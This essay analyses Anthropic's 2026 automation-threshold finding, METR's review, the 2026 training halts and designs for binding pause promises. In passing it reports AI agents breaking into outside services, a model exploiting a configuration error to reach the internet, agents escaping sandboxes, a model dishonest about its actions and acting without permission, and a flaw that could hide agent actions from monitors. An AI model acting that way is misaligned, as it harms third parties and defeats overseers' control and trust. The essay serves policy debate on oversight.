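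Some means of checking now exist. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI has said it intends to bring outside evaluators into its development teams. These evaluators could see internal use, which a rival cannot. But lawyers have warned that American competition law might treat coordination between the largest laboratories as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei wants the government to consider an exemption, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thinks the companies don't need one. Lehane gave no details of the companies' joint work, so it is not known whether they have discussed checking one another.

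## What happened when Anthropic judged its threshold met in November 2026?

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its automation threshold. Its policy did not require it to stop anything. On 30 November it announced it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive called the delay voluntary. Under the rules Anthropic had in May 2025, the same finding would probably have barred it from training that model until it could protect the weights from states.

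### The August report and its private version

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August covered its models up to 15 July. Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models did so well on its best tests that the results could no longer show which was more capable. Research was significantly faster with AI's help, but Anthropic did not believe its speed had doubled yet, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported.

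For that last claim, the company relied on leading indicators, signs that appear before a faster pace shows up in finished models. It wrote in the public report that these pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

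The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than the threshold of 2, but nobody can measure the pace of research to within a few hundredths. Readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic was still some way below the threshold, when its own staff thought it might already have reached it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also said it was "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR criticised the public report more firmly, saying that it "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid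 slowdown calls, research group says*.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published a second, larger study the same day. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for such work, though the companies give it access to their models.

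METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. In October, METR had published a lighter *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR saw only the internal report for that review, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

The main measurement used an index of capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one number, and Anthropic keeps its own version of this index. The Indian Express reports that METR estimated the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also wrote that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

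According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

Anthropic had meanwhile published lower speed-ups, of at least 1.5 in the system card (the technical report released with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5.

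| Date | Document | Speed-up over the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report, public version | Less than 2 |
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report, private version | Just under 2, plausibly more; METR derived 1.97 from one indicator |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Before METR's study | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR's study | 1.9 on the index; about 2 overall |

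These estimates used different data, so the table doesn't show the pace rising month by month. METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. Outsiders therefore could not have made this measurement.

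### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from increasing its training compute faster than before. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that number very uncertain.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used models mainly as assistants, and that AI did not yet make most of its contributions on its own. In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That is close to Cotra's guess that a sustained doubling of progress takes about a tenfold speed-up of labour. But METR gave the polls very little weight, because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

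METR's figures can also be compared with one of the two baselines in Anthropic's definition of the threshold, the pace Anthropic would expect today without a significant contribution from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Dividing 1.9 by 1.2 gives about 1.6, well short of double. The 80% share is uncertain, but this rough calculation suggests that the October measurements alone did not clearly meet the definition.

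The other baseline is the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic has observed without such a contribution. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. If Anthropic's best earlier stretch was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the ratio would again fall to about 1.6. Anthropic had written in August that it was fairly confident factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025. If it was right, some of that faster progress belongs in the baseline.

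Cotra, who works at METR but did not co-write the study, reached the opposite conclusion. She wrote that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed". The definition allows both readings because a company has to estimate what its progress would have been without AI.

METR also cautioned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that models may be improving faster on those than on open-ended research. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop this over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the study and was not confident.

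Readers cannot settle these questions from the published study because the evidence Anthropic removed includes its forecasts for future models and, according to thezvi, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgment more than would be ideal. METR's staff disagreed on some points even with the full data.

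### How the prospectus changed in two weeks

A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe the main risks to its business. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and amended it twice before the sale. Zinner compared the three versions of one paragraph.

In the first version, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* reported that Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that AI-assisted research could advance capabilities faster than its safety measures. On 2 November, Anthropic added that it had previously failed to recognise an acceleration in time and "may imminently meet" its threshold.

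On 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met. It reached this conclusion from its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not from the performance of its current ones. It deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as over the threshold. It was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports.

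Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is dated the day before. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research staff, which is the other way to meet the threshold. Zinner argues that the card and the filing can both be right, because the card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

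He also gives a good reason for counting forecasts as evidence. Benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show a faster trend, the research that produced it is over. A company that waits for benchmarks will make its safety decisions late, which is the failure Anthropic had just admitted to investors.

But a forecast is harder for anyone else to check. In the filing, Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR had seen some of the forecasts but could not publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic declared the threshold met early, as a precaution, or could have done so months before.

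It is also unclear what changed between 2 and 10 November. METR published its findings in between, but Anthropic already had the underlying data. The sale may have mattered, since a company has strong legal reasons not to leave an outdated statement about a known risk in its prospectus. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic's policy would have required it to address the question in its next risk report, so the prospectus probably made the finding public sooner.

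### What the rules of May 2025 would have required

Comparing the two sets of rules requires assuming that the finding would have been the same under both. But the baselines changed between them, and no public calculation seems to convert the old measure of acceleration into the new one.

If the finding did carry over, Anthropic would have been at the higher of its two 2025 levels, AI R&D-5. It had numbered the levels as though a model would replace an entry-level researcher before causing dramatic acceleration. METR's study suggests that the acceleration can come first, since progress had roughly doubled while people were still directing the work.

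Read literally, the level 5 rules barred Anthropic from even storing a model over the threshold without ASL-4 security, which meant protection against states. If Anthropic had expected a future model to cross the threshold, the rules would also have barred it from training the model to that point without that security. News coverage in 2025 gave a similar impression. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that a model that sped up scaling too much would get new protections before the company released it.

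The older rules would probably also have taken effect sooner, because they required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic could hardly have shown this when its estimate was just under two and it had privately admitted that the true figure might be higher. On that reading, the restrictions would have applied by 14 August at the latest. Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, so the restrictions might have affected both runs, as well as the one it planned for November.

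| | Rules of May 2025 | Rules in force in November 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic cannot show it is far enough below the threshold | Anthropic determines that it has met the threshold | Announced the determination on 10 November |
| Training the next model | Barred until ASL-4 security is in place, read literally | Allowed; Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" | Delayed by at least six weeks |
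| Using current models in research | Barred for any model over the threshold | Allowed, with risk reports | Continued, with some delays to new internal models |
| Protecting the weights | At least ASL-4 security | Research projects and logging | Built restricted clusters and fixed known flaws |
| Misalignment | Affirmative case expected | Assess alignment and publish the findings | Moved staff to alignment; promised a report |

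This comparison probably makes the old rules look stricter than they would have been in practice. Karnofsky described heavy pressure inside Anthropic, under those rules, to find that models had not crossed the threshold. With a long halt at stake, staff might have written a different private report in August, or leadership might have changed the rules before November. The 2025 text sets out what Anthropic promised to do if it found that a model had crossed, but Anthropic might never have made that finding.

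### The delay, the held releases and the staff moves

Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January. Amodei wrote in his essay of 30 November that the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. Rojas reports that they came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models efficiently), the teams that make models more capable. Moving them is likely to slow capability research a little while they are away, though how much also depends on Anthropic's total number of researchers.

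Mathur reports that Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and planned to move more research into similar environments. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considered typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The company was also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, partly written by Claude. It began checking significant new algorithms before using them in training, both for safety and for how easily staff could monitor the resulting models.

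The pause on general releases was limited. Anthropic's current models stayed available, and it had updated its Mythos and Fable models in the preceding months. Eadicicco reports that holding models back from both internal and commercial launch had caused what Amodei called "costly delays". Holding them back internally matters more for automated research, because the company's own use of its models speeds up that research.

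But Anthropic kept using the models it already had, including those behind METR's estimate. Its researchers could keep looking for better algorithms during the six weeks and apply them in January. If research continued at twice its old pace, six weeks would produce about as much as 12 weeks used to, although the staff moves and the stricter clusters probably reduced this. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Under the rules of May 2025, Anthropic would have had to wait until it had ASL-4 security, which would probably have taken years.

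### Did the policy cause the delay?

The policy did not require it unless Anthropic had clear evidence of a significant lead over its rivals. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he introduces them as first steps towards the legislation he proposes. His first concern in the essay was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. He had called for a slower pace on 12 September, two months before the determination.

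There are also signs of some connection. Amodei denied only that an incident, or a credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, so the threshold could still have played a part. On 5 November, according to ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised a single report covering the speed of progress inside Anthropic, "where we stand against our Responsible Scaling Policy", and new steps to strengthen safety and security. Anthropic's leaders were therefore thinking about the threshold and the new measures together. The measures also resemble the company's plan for the threshold, which covers security research, monitoring and alignment assessments.

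The simplest explanation is that faster progress led to both the determination and the delay. Anthropic's leaders could see from internal data that research had sped up, worried about it, and would probably have taken similar steps without a written threshold. The policy may still have helped by requiring the company to keep measuring the pace of research and to take a position on it. However, if the policy did not set the length of the delay or the condition for ending it, it did not work as a conditional pause.

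### The report that Anthropic promised

Anthropic has promised a fuller account at least three times. McCandlish expected to publish the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks", the Mythos 5.2 card mentioned plans to publish more soon on trends in acceleration, and the prospectus referred to further reports. Amodei's essay provided the promised account of new safety measures, but it is unclear whether Anthropic has published the analysis of acceleration.

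Anthropic no longer has to make a new affirmative case about misalignment. The nearest equivalent will be its next regular risk report, due by mid-February 2027. By then the company may have started pretraining the model it postponed.

The policy's 30-day rule for riskier internal models could require an earlier analysis of Models 3 and 4, which finished training after the August report's 15 July cut-off. The rule depends on Anthropic's own judgment, so if the company says nothing, it may have concluded that the risks have not grown, or it may not have decided yet.

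### How critics and defenders read the episode

Brinsa thought the most important fact was the difference between the two versions of the August report. Anthropic told the public that it had not reached a factor of two, but told its evaluator, METR, that it might have. In Anthropic's defense, Amodei warned the public about drastically faster progress within a month, and METR saw the private version only because Anthropic had invited it in. But neither point explains why the public version left out the admission that the factor might exceed two, which would have given rivals no useful hint about how to speed up their own research.

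McCandlish accepted that the redactions in METR's study made its work harder to check, and wrote that Anthropic was still weighing this trade-off. He argued that the details would help others go faster, which is a reasonable defence of withholding methods. It is a less convincing defence of withholding the forecasts behind the November determination, since a rival would learn little from a range of expected speed-ups.

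thezvi extrapolated from METR's findings that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away, a forecast METR did not make. He noted that the laboratories could choose to stop, or that others could stop them. The doubling did not surprise him, but he found it notable that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher he cites, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Careful observers had underestimated the pace, which supports thezvi's view that developers may have less time to prepare than they plan for.

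In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), he had also drawn pessimistic conclusions from the original prospectus. He wrote that the company's core business plan was to have AI build better AI, that it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise, and that it would not slow down unless the industry did. A month later Anthropic delayed its next model alone, but the delay was only six weeks, so it is weak evidence against the claim that the company would not slow down by itself. His reading of the business plan is harder to dismiss. A company that tells investors it needs automated research to compete has a strong reason to keep any halt short.

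In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), his response to the November essay, he acknowledged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but he called the standard it sets for other companies "woefully inadequate". He also doubted the case for racing towards superintelligence to lead on safety, since Amodei himself says a company can influence others from second place.

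Some critics doubted Anthropic's motives. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, described Amodei's essay as a bid for regulation that would rely on evaluators with ties to Anthropic and its supporters. Evaluators' conflicts of interest are a real problem, as Karnofsky has acknowledged, but the argument does not fit this episode very well. METR, the evaluator involved, reported that Anthropic's public account had understated the acceleration. It reported this two weeks before the company's shares began trading, after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

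## What would a promise to halt have to contain?

Anthropic's six-week delay was one of several halts in 2026, and no automation threshold required any of them. Most followed an incident or a bad test result. They are still useful for designing a promise about automated research, because each left the company to make decisions that a binding promise would have to settle in advance.

### The halts of 2026

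OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest run until 28 August. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI itself decided when the large run was safe enough to restart.

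In September, an internal OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Unlike the August halt, this one also covered running the models inside the company. OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn any released product. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, got out of their sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred frontier training from the internet and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the halt began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security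 concerns*.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote on 30 November in the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They also called it imperative to continue building smarter AI. The pause lasted only eleven days, but during it OpenAI stopped the activity that matters most for automated research, the use of its best models inside the company.

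OpenAI also cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. In an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the decision was separate from the September pause. It stopped only the release, and hopes to train the same base model further and build later models from it. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A company that treats withholding a model as ordinary quality control may do it without any promise, but it has no duty to do it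 next time.

Anthropic paused some of its training environments in August, the same summer it found that Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. Its automation threshold cannot have required the pause, because the company maintained in its risk report that month that it had not met the threshold.

A break-in is a good trigger in some respects, because it happens on a particular date and the victim can confirm it. OpenAI stopped work quickly after incidents for which it had no written rule, whereas Anthropic took from August to November to decide whether its progress had doubled. But a company that waits for an incident stops only after something has gone wrong, and it could double its pace of research without any incident to prompt a halt.

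### A trigger that outsiders can measure

A promise about automated research needs a numerical threshold that someone other than the developer can measure. Full automation is a poor threshold. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* reviewed Anthropic's evidence on how well its models do research and concluded that it does not show when to expect full automation. The pace of progress is easier to measure, but the measurements are very uncertain, so the wording of the promise matters.

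METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic had promised to halt when METR's measure reached 2, the promise would have applied if it referred to the top of the interval, but not if it referred to the central estimate. If it referred to the bottom, Anthropic could have continued until progress was probably much more than twice as fast. With an interval this wide, the choice between its two ends matters more than whether the threshold is 2 or 2.5.

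The developer could also publish a simpler measure regularly and let others work out the trend. Altman and Brockman propose perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that they call it the closest thing to an IQ for models and promise to publish OpenAI's results. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Outsiders could still use it to follow one company over time if that company's method stayed the same. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* had recommended that laboratories track the pace of their software progress as an early warning sign, but outsiders can't check the trend if a company tracks it privately.

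### What stops, and what lets it start again

A promise to halt "training" can mean very different things. Under a rule worded like the August pause, Heron's developer would have stopped some reinforcement learning while Heron went on doing research, whereas a rule worded like the September halt would have left Heron idle. A halt may also leave smaller projects running. UA.News reports that Amodei acknowledged, in the notes to his November essay, that smaller-scale research continued during Anthropic's six-week delay and would make up some of the lost time. A checkable promise would list the activities that stop and specify how much computing power the remaining experiments may use.

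The promise would also say what ends the halt. OpenAI's September halt ended with a serious test, but OpenAI chose the test while the halt was under way. According to a statement quoted in The Tribune, the company found no way onto the internet that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. Difficult routes could still exist, as could easy ones that the monitors would catch. This may be a sensible standard, since no computer system is perfectly sealed. But outsiders learned what the standard was at the same time as they learned that OpenAI had met it, so they could not judge whether the company had chosen one it knew it could meet.

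OpenAI has a small rule that avoids this problem. If its monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule sets a trigger and a deadline, and it makes pausing the default when the teams are unsure. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised anything similar for the pace of research.

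thezvi suggested a halt with a visible end after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. He wanted Anthropic, which he thought was ahead, to release no new model at the level of Opus or Mythos until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released its next upgrade or somebody else plausibly caught up. Anyone can check a date or a rival's release. Anthropic's own competitor clause depends instead on whether the company believes it still has a significant lead.

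### Who decides, and what a breach costs

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). There is no sign that the restart was unsafe. But if OpenAI had needed an outsider's agreement to resume, someone could have checked the repairs first.

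METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three said they intended to explore accountability mechanisms such as oversight by third parties or boards. In 2025, according to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, decisions still went to bodies such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, Google DeepMind's safety councils, and Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust. Of these, only the Trust could be considered an outside body. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay Astra, but the government had no formal role in ending the delay.

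The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest thing to an outside judge. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who work alongside a bank's own staff. thezvi praises the commitment but thinks the companies have not provided the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. Even with full access, evaluators who can only report problems do not decide whether work resumes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could become a judge, but it would be judging the companies that founded it.

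A judge's verdict needs consequences. If a company would gain *G* by ignoring a halt, faces a penalty *F* for doing so and has a probability *p* of getting caught, the penalty deters it on financial grounds only if

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose obeying would cost $600 million and the company thinks it has an even chance of getting caught. The penalty then has to exceed $1.2 billion to deter a violation. Under a voluntary policy, the penalty is bad publicity, unhappy employees and perhaps lost customers. These can be considerable, but nobody can predict how large they will be. If Altman and Brockman are right about the cost of the September pause, a company that stops bears the cost immediately, while one that continues may never face a penalty.

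Some of the companies' documents serve a legal function, but most of these don't contain the thresholds. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. It is separate from the Preparedness Framework, and it covers models used only inside the company in some cases where the risk comes from models circumventing oversight. Anthropic also wrote a separate framework for the California law. thezvi cites this as proof that a company can submit one document to satisfy the law and keep another "for real". A company could therefore write a strict halt into its voluntary policy and leave it out of the document that regulators read.

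### Notice before the text changes

In 2023 Anthropic promised that it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would give early warning of ASL-4 models. It dropped that promise in October 2024. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed this out in May 2025, on the day Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3 protections. The main page listing the policy's versions did not explicitly mention the removal, which Anthropic discussed only in a linked PDF of the edits. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the detailed warning tests were still missing.

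The change had been public for seven months, so publication alone was not enough. A company should announce plainly that it is weakening a promise, then wait before the change takes effect. Suppose Heron's developer realises on 1 January that Heron will cross the threshold in March, and immediately announces a looser rule. With a 90-day notice period, the old rule would still be in force in March, and Heron would have to stop, at least until April. But a developer that saw the crossing coming a year ahead could announce the looser rule early enough to avoid stopping. A stronger version would apply a looser rule only to models whose training begins after the change.

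OpenAI gave partial notice in August when it announced that it was rewriting its framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The announcement did not specify which promises OpenAI would keep.

### How the two policies measure up

The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for automated research with these requirements. The Anthropic column describes the policy in force since July 2026. The OpenAI column describes the rule for Critical self-improvement in the framework OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

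| A checkable promise needs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger others can measure | Partly: doubled progress is a number, but Anthropic estimates both baselines | Partly: a model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time; the other indicator has no test score |
| A named activity that stops | No: pausing is optional unless Anthropic has clear evidence of a lead | Partly: "further development", which may not include internal use |
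| Conditions for resuming | No | Partly: OpenAI must specify a Critical standard, and has not published one for self-improvement |
| An outside judge | No: outside reviewers can criticise a risk report but cannot stop work | No: the chief executive decides, and the board can overrule him |
| A cost for breach | None stated | None stated |
| Notice before changes | Partly: Anthropic consults its Trust and keeps a public changelog | No: leadership can change the framework in the same way it makes other decisions |

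OpenAI's rule is closer to a promise to halt, but Anthropic's trigger is easier to check. Anthropic's 2025 policy was stronger than its current one on which activity would stop and when it could resume, because it barred training until the company reached a security standard. But the 2025 policy had no outside judge or penalty, and Anthropic replaced it before the ban took effect.

### Waiting periods

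On 30 November Anthropic adopted a rule that avoids several of these problems by not measuring capability. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at developing that model's successors, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. The rule specifies which activity must stop and when it can resume.

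He also wants a legal version for new models that are significantly more powerful than earlier ones. It would last 60 to 90 days, with narrow exceptions for safety work, and a government agency could extend it significantly.

The effect depends on how long it takes to build a generation of models. If work on the next generation starts only when the wait is over, then

generations per year = 52 ÷ (weeks of work + weeks of waiting).

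| Work per generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 5.2 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 1 week | 52 | 17.3 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait cuts the number of generations by about a sixth if they otherwise take ten weeks each, and by two thirds if they take one week. So the wait slows a company most when its research is fastest, which is when people would have the least time to react. However fast the research becomes, a company that waits 14 days each time can complete at most 26 generations a year, and one that waits 90 days can complete about four.

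These figures overstate the effect, because older models can keep working during the wait. Suppose the previous model does the same research at half the speed. In 14 days it would do a week's worth of the new model's work, so a ten-week generation would take 11 weeks, and the company would build 4.7 generations a year instead of 4.3. With a 90-day wait it would build 3.2 instead of 2.3. If a generation took the new model only one week, the old model could build a successor in two, and even a 90-day wait would not limit the number of models much. The wait would still limit how quickly each model's abilities could feed into the next, which is the loop Amodei wants to slow.

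People who want a stricter rule have other reasons to doubt the 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes how much shorter it is than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone. He says that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, so a company following the same rule could make many small improvements and never trigger the wait. The 14 days start when training ends, so a developer might use a partly trained model for research before then, unless the rule forbids it. A careful company might spend at least two weeks on testing anyway.

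Those who think even this is too much can point out that a fixed wait treats harmless and dangerous models alike. It also requires someone to separate safety research from capability research, although making a model follow instructions more reliably serves both. A law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a Chinese developer kept building a generation every ten weeks, a six-month lead would equal 2.6 generations. An American developer with a 90-day wait would build about 2.9 fewer generations a year and lose its lead in about 11 months. With a 14-day wait, the lead would last three years. Chinese developers that learn by copying American models would slow down too, so both leads would probably last longer.

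### Safety cases before training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, but usually to judge whether a system is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's rule, training would stop by default whenever the documents were missing, whatever the model could do.

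The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which training is blocked. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Companies should store records of what agents do in a form nobody can alter, and use partly trained versions of a model to attack their own security.

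OpenAI also suggests who should be responsible. Several senior managers, such as the chief scientist and the head of safety, would review a training run's safety case, and each could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Executives in charge of the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. This is the only design discussed here that would penalize individuals for carelessness, but the company itself would impose the penalties, and everyone with a veto would work for it.

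The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not have applied to a finished Heron doing research inside the company. OpenAI has since required a safety review before internal use. It also calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power do not face. Critics could say that this lets a company continue with a weak case. OpenAI could reply that having to match the rigour of a nuclear plant before training anything would mean stopping indefinitely, which Altman has ruled out as the aim. He wrote in September that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

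Altman and Brockman extended the idea to capability levels on 30 November. They want flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people. Before moving up a level, a company would have to prove that it had protected itself against that level's risks, beginning with whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. They would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control by building it. UA.News points out that they did not explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

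Amodei does want the government to enforce the rules. His proposed law would let regulators block training and internal use as well as public release. His preferred way to slow frontier AI development is to ban training and deploying models above a capability threshold, set by an agency, without adequate safeguards. This is a conditional pause much like the one Anthropic dropped from its policy in February, except that it would be legally binding and someone outside the company would judge whether the conditions were met.

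thezvi supports most of this but wants to know how it would have teeth. He doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that Meta or xAI, or for that matter Anthropic, could not game if they chose to. Other critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. A draft bill that it had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and one of its lobbyists promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the accusation is misplaced, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, while this debate is public.

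A national law would also not cover developers in other countries. Anthropic has written that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes such an agreement as an extremely complex form of arms control. thezvi wishes Amodei would say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei would still object, rivals are not his main reason for continuing, and better verification would not persuade him to stop.
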